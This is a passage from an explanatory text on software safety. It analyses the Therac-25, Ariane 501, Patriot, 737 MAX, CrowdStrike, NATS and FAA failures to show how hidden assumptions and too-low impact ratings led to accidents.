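The radiation overloaded the dose sensors, so they registered far too little. The screen showed 6 units out of the 202 requested, with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient was trying to get off the table when the second burst hit him. He died five months later.

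AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died three weeks later.

Observers disagree about how much the display mattered. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of an accident that killed two patients, lists the poor interface, the obscure message and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently alongside the software bugs. Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue". Both views seem partly right. A better display would not have prevented the first burst in March, but a machine that refused to continue after "Malfunction 54" would have prevented the second.

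Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler clinic, worked out the cause. He and the operator repeated her steps until they could produce the malfunction, and found that it depended on typing fast. AECL could not reproduce it either, until Hager explained the speed. That helps to explain how the fault survived years of use. An operator who was new to the machine, or a tester working carefully through a script, would probably take longer than eight seconds. Ed Miller of the FDA concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very short interval. (Timing faults also had a part in the North American blackout of 2003 and a failure of British air traffic control in 2026, which later sections describe.)

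Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book *Safeware*, makes Miller's point more bluntly. She calls the software untestable, meaning that standard testing would most likely have missed the known errors. If so, another 2,700 hours of the same use would not have been worthwhile. It would have been better to analyse how the routines shared memory, simplify the design, or fit hardware that stopped the beam whatever the software did.

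The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for independent safeguards. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. After the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the machine's settings triggered the same bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers. The two models differed in other ways too, but it is rare to be able to compare the same software fault with and without an independent safeguard.

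### The counter fault: a byte that rolled over to zero

On 17 January 1987, a different fault caused a second accident at the Yakima hospital. The operator had used the mirror position to line up the patient, then pressed "set" to move the turntable back for treatment.

During treatment setup, the program ran a test routine several hundred times. On each pass, the routine added 1 to a counter. If the counter was not zero, a second routine checked the turntable's position. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass, adding 1 to 255 produced 0 and the second routine skipped its check.

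The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero. The turntable was still in the mirror position, but the machine recorded no fault and fired the full beam with neither the X-ray target nor the sweeping magnets in use. It then paused, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient, who was due to receive 86 rads in total, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications of the overdose.

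AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. A careful reader of the code might well have found the mistake without any fast typing, because it lies in one instruction and the size of one variable.

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and the suspension lasted until August. According to an internal FDA memorandum, the agency could not find every way the software might fail. AECL's final plan corrected the known bugs and added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, along with a separate device that showed the turntable's position. An outside consultant then inspected the most dangerous parts of the code. The inspection found no incorrect paths in the code that swept the beam and selected its energy, but this did not give much confidence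 because the code was so complicated. After three deaths from overdose, AECL decided to protect those two functions with interlocks that worked without the computer, as the Therac-20 had.

### Ariane 501: a function the rocket did not need

AECL built the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine without the hardware interlocks that its older Therac-20 had. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket kept a software alignment function running after liftoff, as the older Ariane 4 had required, although the new rocket did not need it.

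The first Ariane 5, flight 501, lifted off on 4 June 1996. Two navigation units measured the rocket's position and movement for the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. The units' design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4, on which, according to the journalist Furniss, it had flown 57 successful launches.

Before a launch, a navigation unit has to work out which way is down and which way is north. This alignment takes 45 minutes or more, and the calculation is meaningless once the rocket moves. On Ariane 4, the alignment function nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let controllers stop the countdown in its last seconds and restart quickly, without a new alignment, so they could still use a short launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989.

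Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked well.

The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 64-bit format, which can hold extremely large values. The software then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. If a value does not fit, the processor signals an error. Programmers can add instructions to handle this error, but these add to the processor's work, and the project had set a target of using no more than 80% of its capacity.

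The engineers therefore looked for the conversions that needed protection, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal velocity variable, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4, the velocity variable could not approach its limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables. The code also did not include the reasons for leaving them unprotected, so outside reviewers had little chance of questioning those reasons.

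About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number no longer fitted into 16 bits. The specification required a navigation unit to report any such error and shut down its processor so that the other unit could take over. This made sense for a broken circuit, but the backup unit had been running the same program on the same flight. It shut down first, as specified, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

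After shutting down, the active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used them as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles fully to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up under aerodynamic forces.

The number that caused the failure was no longer needed by then. Switching off the alignment function at lift-off would have prevented the error, and confining the error to that function could have allowed the unit to go on navigating. The Board recommended both changes, and also that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates. It traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures.

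#### The tests that nobody ran

The project had two good opportunities to find the fault on the ground. One was to test a navigation unit by itself. Engineers cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration in a laboratory, but they can feed a unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable imitates the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran it, because the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

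The other opportunity was the simulation of complete flights. The engineers originally planned to include real navigation units, using a method that the Board describes as the cheaper of two. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead. They had several reasons:

- They considered the units fully qualified already.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software.
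- They could simulate the failure of a unit only with a model.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which would have made it harder to connect them.

The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but objected that the simulation was supposed to check the whole system for this particular rocket, and that neither earlier qualification nor success on Ariane 4 could replace that check. A model of the unit would probably not have revealed the problem, since people who believe that a unit works normally model it as working. When investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory after the accident, it failed in the same way.

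The loss did not result from general carelessness. The Board praised the quality of the engineering and the documentation, and it noted that reviewers in a programme of this size deal with thousands of problems. One of its recommendations was that reviewers consider the substance of the arguments, and not just whether the verifications had been done. A checklist of completed tests would have shown no gap, because the missing test was not on it.

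Furniss reported that the corrective measures could cost up to $320 million. The inquiry did not estimate the cost of the missing tests, but one set of simulated signals would very likely have cost far less.

### Patriot at Dhahran: a clock that fell behind

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. A Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

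The designers built the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour in Europe. A battery was supposed to move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army used the Patriot against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, and generally kept the batteries in fixed positions.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the system was switched on. To track a target, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. Computers store fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. For one tenth, that sum begins 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and never ends, just as the decimal for one third never ends. The Patriot's computer had 24-bit registers, so it had to cut the sum off after 23 binary places, which made each tenth of a second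 too short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

An error of 0.0000000954 seconds in each tenth of a second is far too small to matter over an hour, but over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, it adds up to 0.343 seconds. This agrees with the clock error that GAO gives for that period.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the tracking window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
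| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO calls the window in the last column the range gate. When the radar first detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed only a limited area around that point. If the object appeared there, the system treated it as a Scud and followed it. An error in the time shifted this area. The distances in the table are the clock error multiplied by a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, so a slower target would have produced a smaller shift.

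Patriot officials told GAO that the system lost a Scud once the radar's search window had shifted by 50% or more, which took about 20 hours. The shift was then 137 metres, which implies a window about 275 metres deep. After 100 hours the window had shifted by two and a half times its depth, and the radar was searching where there was no missile.

The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed that the window had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They still corrected the software and released the new version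 on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long that was. They presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached the base the next day, after delays in wartime transport.

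The missing calculation needed no access to the code, because the shift grows in proportion to running time, so 20% after 8 hours means 50% after 20. With that number, the Army could have told every battery to restart at least once or twice a day. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Crews had to shut a Patriot down for one to two hours to install each new version of the software, which the Army modified six times during the conflict. The Patriot had no independent safeguard against a wrong clock, but an instruction to restart in the message of 21 February could have protected it.

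GAO established that the clock error kept the battery from tracking the Scud, but not that a Patriot would otherwise have destroyed it, since a battery can track a missile and still fail to hit it.

### What the old conditions had hidden

All three systems had a reassuring record. Leveson estimates that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Each record depended on something outside the software. The editing fault did no harm on the Therac-20 because of that machine's protective circuits. The unprotected conversion was safe on Ariane 4 because that rocket gained horizontal velocity slowly. The Patriot's clock was accurate enough as long as crews moved the battery every few hours. Each accident happened after somebody changed the conditions that had kept an existing fault harmless.

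The particular risk of reusing software is that the new owner gets the program and its reputation, but often no list of the conditions behind that reputation. Leveson and Turner warn that safety is a property of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself, and they think that rewriting a program from scratch may be safer in many cases. They give no figures for this, and there is a serious argument against it, since a new program has new faults and no track record. The Ariane engineers were right to be wary of changing code that worked, but they could have kept nearly all of it if they had switched off one function.

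A more practical remedy is to write down the conditions the software was written for and compare them with the new ones. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board asked the project to identify every assumption in its code about the values it would receive. That would have caught the velocity value, and a similar list for the Patriot would have included the assumed running time. Such a list would not have been enough for the Therac-25, because the older machine's protection was in its circuits and nobody would have found it by reading the program. The engineers would also have had to ask what each piece of hardware they were removing did.

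The cases call for different kinds of checking. The Therac-25 had coding faults, and the best protection was close analysis of the code combined with an interlock. On Ariane 501, the navigation units behaved as specified, so more verification against the specification would have found nothing. The engineers needed validation against the new trajectory. The Patriot had a rounding error that was tolerable in the use its designers had planned, but after delivery the Army used it outside those conditions. The useful check was a new calculation during the war, when the first field data arrived.

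The Therac-25 is the best known of the three, but the least typical in that coding errors contributed to its accidents. Leveson writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding errors, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the same view of accidents to modern aircraft.

The three organisations also judged failure improbable in different ways. Only AECL wrote down a probability. The Ariane engineers treated software as correct until someone found a fault, and the Patriot officials guessed how soldiers would use their equipment. An assessor applying a standard that asks for a likelihood could have challenged AECL's number, but could easily have overlooked the other two assumptions because they did not look like estimates of risk.

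## Accidents in which the impact was rated too low

AECL believed that the Therac-25's software would almost never select the wrong mode. Boeing's engineers made a different mistake with the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. They accepted that a new flight-control function might act when it shouldn't, but expected little harm if it did. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

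A rating that is too low leads to shallow checking even when everyone follows the rules. Engineers can rate a function too low by considering only what it is meant to do, and not what else it can do. They can also estimate how a component's failure would affect one user but forget how many users share it.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a handling aid with power over the tail

Boeing gave the MAX bigger engines than earlier 737s, and mounted them higher and further forward to fit them under the low wing. At a high angle of attack, when the nose points well above the direction of travel, the engine housings produce lift that pushes the nose up further and makes the control column feel too light. American rules require the force needed to pull the column back to increase steadily as an aircraft approaches a stall, the point at which the wing no longer produces enough lift, so that pilots can feel the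 stall coming.

Boeing dealt with this with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. Airline pilots rarely fly that close to a stall, so many would never have encountered it in normal service.

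The trouble began when the angle reading was wrong.

1. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS tilted the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds.
3. The pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still high.

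On older 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the tail's motor from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled that protection for MCAS because a pilot near a stall would be pulling back just when it had to work.

The specification included each of these steps and the code carried them out, so a tester checking MCAS against its written requirements would have passed it on every one.

#### The assumed four seconds

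Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the class for a significant extra burden on the crew. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* on the first crash, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), they assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail and start correcting it within about four seconds, in line with official guidance.

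The tail moved at about 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would tilt by 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily reverse. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees with the aircraft already diving and gaining speed. The rating therefore depended on a guess about how quickly people would react, much like the controllability score for cars.

Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by moving the tail directly, without feeding in a false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) pointed out in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that a false angle reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The crews who crashed had to pick out the tail movement from several other problems that the test pilots had not faced, and Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in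 the crews' manual.

Boeing also had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. One pilot's result does not show that most crews would be slow, but the rating depends mainly on the slowest crews, because a catastrophic failure has to be extremely improbable across a whole fleet.

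A stricter rating would have changed the design of MCAS. The system was allowed to rely on one sensor because the effect of a failure was rated only "major". Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a stricter rating would have ruled that design out. More tests of the code would not have helped, since the code had no error to find.

#### More authority under the same rating

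The first version of MCAS acted only in sharp turns at high speed, when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high load on its wings, and it could tilt the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS in 2016 to cover this. A slow stall puts no unusual load on the wings, so the engineers dropped the load condition. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because the tail has less effect at low speed.

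Boeing's redesign of MCAS on the 737 MAX made the system about four times as powerful and removed one of the two conditions that had kept it from activating by mistake. In the first version, a false angle-of-attack reading in level flight would not have activated it. Boeing reassessed the hazard after the redesign but did not change its rating.

Boeing reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one because the crew would fully reverse each movement. But two uncorrected activations add up to 5 degrees of tilt, and if the crew reverses only part of each movement, the remaining tilt accumulates.

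On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. In response to the false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

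#### What the regulator saw

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf, and it had delegated approval of much of the MAX in this way. This is practical because the manufacturer has far more engineers who understand the aircraft. But the FAA still has to know which parts to examine itself, and it learns that largely from the manufacturer's ratings.

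A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reviewed the approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019). They found that Boeing had not updated some of the approval documents as MCAS changed. Separate groups inside the FAA received fragments of information about the function, and nobody there assessed it as a whole. The panel thought that technical staff would probably have asked for a special review of this new use of the tail if they had known the details.

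Boeing had a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. According to the House committee, employees worried in an internal discussion in 2013 that calling it a new function would mean more approval work and more pilot training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. The committee found that several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result, and that none reported it to the agency.

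After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a software change the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 coped. The agency sent pilots a reminder of the procedure for a runaway tail and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months after the estimate.

#### Whether better pilots would have coped

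Some people in the industry defended the rating because 737 pilots learn to switch off the tail's electric motor, which stops MCAS. The evening before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same false reading on the same aircraft. They switched the motor off and landed safely. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was travelling as a passenger and had no flying duties.

The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA had sent its reminder, which described repeated nose-down movements caused by a false angle reading but did not mention MCAS. They also switched the motor off, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand. When they switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more. American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian final report paid too little attention to how the crew had flown, including their speed. The investigators may well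 be right, but this makes little difference to the rating, because a safe design has to allow for crews who are startled and make mistakes.

MIL-STD-882E would have given a different result because its software index does not depend on how fast people react. MCAS moved the tail without anyone's approval, which puts it in control category 1 or 2, and a failure could kill everyone on board. Both categories give an index of 1 when the impact is catastrophic, so the developers would have had to do the full set of analyses. Those analyses would not necessarily have revealed the reliance on a single sensor, but they would have required someone to examine the design in detail.

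The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It activates once for each real event, and pilots can always overpower it with the column. These changes limit what the function can do to the aircraft when its input is wrong.

### CrowdStrike: content that could stop a computer

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was for Falcon, a program that watches for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where one invalid attempt to read memory stops the whole machine.

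CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New program code went through long testing, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Small content files, which defined the suspicious behaviour the program should look for, went to all customers at once, sometimes several times a day. The company treated these files as data rather than code. It had good reason to send them quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly and a customer who waits a week for a new rule is unprotected for that week.

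The company's own *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) describes how the fault developed.

1. In February 2024 the company added a new type of detection rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20 values.
2. In the tests, and in the first rules that customers received, field 21 contained a wildcard, meaning "match anything". Falcon therefore never needed the missing value.
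3. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that looked for something specific in field 21.
4. A checking program, the Content Validator, examined the new rule before release. It had the same definition of 21 fields, so the rule looked correct.
5. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The validator checked the rule against the definition, but the mistake was in the code that was supposed to match the definition, so checking more rules this way would not have found it. A single test on an ordinary computer, with a specific value in field 21, would have caused a crash. As with Ariane 501, the missing test would have been easy to run, but several months of trouble-free use had made it look unnecessary.

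CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Most machines that had crashed could not fetch the correction because they crashed again each time they started, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble answering calls. Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

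If a crash like this affects one office computer and a technician can repair it in a quarter of an hour, almost any reasonable scheme would give the fault a low rating. The rating changes when the same file reaches everybody, because repairing 8.5 million machines at that rate takes about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for more than a thousand people.

Adding up the hours still understates the harm, because the machines failed at the same time. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 computers and each crashes once in ten years. If the crashes come at random times, a technician deals with about two a week, and staff use another computer in the meantime. If all 1,000 crash on the same morning, the average number of crashes per year is the same, but staff have no working computer to switch to. A rating based on one machine would be the same in both cases.

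Releasing an update in stages reduces this kind of impact but doesn't make a fault less likely. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released its code in stages, and after the outage it began doing the same with content. The drawback is that 99% of customers wait an hour longer for protection against a new attack. For most rules that delay seems minor, though a company facing a fast-moving attack might reasonably disagree.

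CrowdStrike warned in its terms of service that the product was not designed for hazardous settings that need fail-safe performance. Emergency call centres and hospitals installed it anyway, partly because they are obvious targets for attackers. The terms may determine who pays for the damage, but they did not change the effects of releasing the file. Nor could the people responsible for the release have learned from the terms how many ambulances depended on the product.

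### UK air traffic control: safe flights and a lost service

In British airspace, computers usually pass flight details from one controller to the next. Part of that system has failed twice in three years at NATS, the company that runs the air traffic service. Both failures grounded hundreds of thousands of passengers, but as far as the investigations have shown, neither put an aircraft in danger.

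#### One flight plan in 2023

On 28 August 2023 a subsystem that reads incoming flight plans stopped working. NATS (2023) traced the cause to a plan in which two waypoints (named points on the route) had the same name. The software could not process the route and went into a fail-safe mode. The backup then received the same plan and did the same, just as the two navigation units on Ariane 501 had shut down one after the other.

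The supplier delivered the system and finished testing in August 2018, and it had processed more than 15 million plans since, according to The Stack. Computer Weekly reports that investigators believed the primary system had behaved as its programmers intended and had not failed. Its designers wanted to keep bad data away from controllers, and stopping was safe for that purpose. They seem to have given less weight to how stopping would affect everyone else's flight plans. Setting the one plan aside for a person to examine would also have protected controllers, and the other flights could have carried on.

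The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers, according to The Independent (2024). An independent panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million, as International Airport Review reports, and made 34 recommendations.

#### One millisecond in 2026

The failure of 8 September 2026 occurred in a different, older part of the system. In a preliminary report eight days later, NATS (2026) blamed a previously unknown defect in the software that holds flight plans and gives aircraft their identification codes. An aircraft transmits its code so that controllers can match its radar dot to a flight plan. Computers usually allocate the codes automatically, but controllers can also request one.

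Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* reports that at 10:00 someone made a valid manual request for a code, linked to an ordinary flight plan. While the software was processing the request, a more urgent message arrived. The software paused the request to handle the message, as it should, but then did not resume correctly and produced corrupted data, which spread to some later updates.

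This was a race condition. The fault occurred only if the urgent message arrived during the millisecond when the software had changed part of a value but not the rest. The editing fault on the Therac-25 had a window of eight seconds, 8,000 times as long.

Such a fault can stay hidden for years. Suppose controllers make ten manual requests a day, and an urgent message arrives at random about once a minute. The chance that a message lands in one particular millisecond is 1 in 60,000, so the two events would coincide about once in 16 years. A test team that tried 1,000 requests would have less than a 2% chance of seeing the fault. Programmers are more likely to find it by reading the code for places where an interruption can catch a half-finished update, and they can then block interruptions during the update.

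There was an early sign of trouble. At 10:02 the link between this software and the London Area Control system, which handles flights above about 24,500 feet over England and Wales, dropped for 45 seconds. Engineers logged the event and found no hardware fault. By 13:25 NATS's chief executive was telling government officials that a major incident was under way. (Airways Magazine notes that NATS's timeline gives no time zone, so the interval between the two is uncertain.)

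The link was designed to drop to keep a serious data error from spreading. Without it, controllers lost some of their live flight data and had to transfer aircraft to neighbouring centres manually. That takes more work, so NATS limited or stopped departures to reduce the number of aircraft each controller had to handle. Airports then filled with aircraft that could not leave, and some arriving flights had to land elsewhere. Controllers could see every aircraft on radar and talk to its pilots throughout.

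NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, against a forecast of about 8,000. It says more than 2,000 flights were late, cancelled or diverted, and that this figure does not cover all the disruption. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that measures the scale of such events, estimated that 450,000 passengers had a cancellation or a delay of over two hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*. Engineers restored the flight data system within three and a half hours, but restrictions continued into the evening and airline schedules took several days to recover.

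Radar, radio and the practised manual procedures were a good independent safeguard because they did not need the corrupted data. They kept people safe from a fault nobody knew about, but they could handle only about three quarters of the traffic. A safeguard that is fully adequate for one kind of harm can be inadequate for another, so a rating that credits it has to state which harm it covers.

The impact rating depends on what the scale counts. On a scale that counts only injuries, a fault that leaves every aircraft safe belongs near the bottom. MIL-STD-882E also counts financial loss, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre's central estimate of $44 million is well above the standard's $10 million threshold for a catastrophe. Neither scale is wrong, but an organisation that counts only injuries will have little reason to spend heavily on guarding against a fault that can strand half a million people.

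The Cyber Monitoring Centre argues that NATS's reliance on legacy software increases the risk from unidentified defects. NATS's record only partly supports this. The 2026 fault was in old code, but the 2023 fault was in a replacement that had been running for five years. The more useful lesson from the two failures is that a fault in one subsystem could disrupt the whole service, whatever the subsystem's age.

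#### Where the reviews stand

NATS has told engineers to work around the fault while it tests a permanent correction, which its supplier had delivered by the time of the preliminary report. Leaving a known defect in a live system during testing is defensible when a workaround exists, and CrowdStrike's experience shows what can happen when new code is rushed out. NATS promised a full investigation by 7 November, 60 days after the failure. When it wrote the preliminary report, it was still working out the exact timing and whether anything else had made the collision more likely.

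The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, has set up an independent review. It plans an initial report by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*. The review will also cover a separate disruption at NATS's Prestwick centre on 21 September, which CAPA's *UK CAA calls for airline, airport input on Sep-2026 technical incident* attributes to a local network fault.

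In June 2026, the CAA closed the last two recommendations from the 2023 failure (CAA, 2026). One was for NATS to review its contingency plans so that as much airspace as possible stays open in a major disruption, with few or no restrictions. The regulator was satisfied that NATS had fully met the intent of this recommendation. Less than three months later, in September, another failure forced NATS to stop departures. This does not prove that the regulator was wrong, because the two failures were in different systems and three quarters of the flights still went ahead. But the regulator judged the plans from evidence that NATS supplied, and the September failure is their first serious test since that judgement.

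### The US ground stop of November 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours because its network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radio and radar kept working, and that controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. The failure contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

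The nationwide ground stop started with one router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. In FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the head of the FAA blames a bad installation. A contractor's technician tried and failed to install the router in October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fibre line had a fault, and forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris (2026), blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Both explanations could be true, but neither explains why one remote site could disturb most of the country's control centres. The FAA's head told Congress that the incident had exposed a weakness in the network's design.

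A technician who sees a router as a minor component at one radio site might reasonably treat a difficult installation as a local problem. But the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. If each installation had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong in this way, the chance of at least one such event over the whole programme would be about 97%. The failure on 13 November took only one. The FAA has since switched off the function involved on more than 60 other routers and suspended further installations.

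### How far a rating should reach

One way to avoid these errors is to rate a component by the worst harm it could do to everyone it could reach, given the worst input it could receive, but taken literally, this would put far too much software in the top class. A word processor could garble a drug dose, and a spreadsheet could misstate the load on a bridge. If every program gets the highest rating, the ratings can't be used to decide where to spend money on verification.

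A narrower test would have caught most of the cases above. For a function that moves something, engineers can ask what happens if its input is wrong and it uses all the power the design gives it. For MCAS the answer was a dive, which engineers could have worked out without estimating how often a sensor fails. For a shared component, they can ask how many users would lose it at once, and whether those users could manage without it. CrowdStrike already knew how many machines it updated, and the FAA already had a map of its network.

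It is harder to discover who depends on a component indirectly. CrowdStrike could count its customers' computers but not the patients whose care depended on them, and an airline has no access to the code in NATS's flight data system. Users are sometimes better placed than the supplier to rate that part of the impact. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, advises organisations to plan for risks in the systems they depend on as well as those they own. A hospital can prepare for a faulty security update without knowing what the fault will be, by keeping a few computers on different security software or having staff practise a paper procedure.

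Ratings also go out of date. Boeing quadrupled the power of MCAS during development, and a shared service gains users one contract at a time, without any single change large enough to prompt a review. A fixed trigger for reassessment would help, such as a rise in a function's limit or a doubling of its users. The new assessment would have to cover the assumptions as well as the arithmetic, because Boeing reassessed MCAS in 2016 but kept the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

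## Counts of failures across many systems

An account of a single accident can explain how a fault led to harm, but not how common that kind of fault is. Anyone deciding where to spend money on checking needs to know at which stage of a project dangerous mistakes usually get in. Several researchers have sorted many incidents into categories to find out. They use different categories, but they all trace a large share of the mistakes to wrong or missing requirements for what the system should do.

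### Where dangerous mistakes get in

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system failed. The failures crushed and trapped people, released gas, spilled acid and tilted a drilling rig. HSE chose one primary cause for each incident and assigned it to a stage in the system's life. FM Link's trade news report *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentage for each stage, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

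| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Inadequate specifications caused three times as many incidents as mistakes in design and implementation. Another 12 incidents began after their systems were in use, so deeper checking of the new systems would probably not have prevented them.

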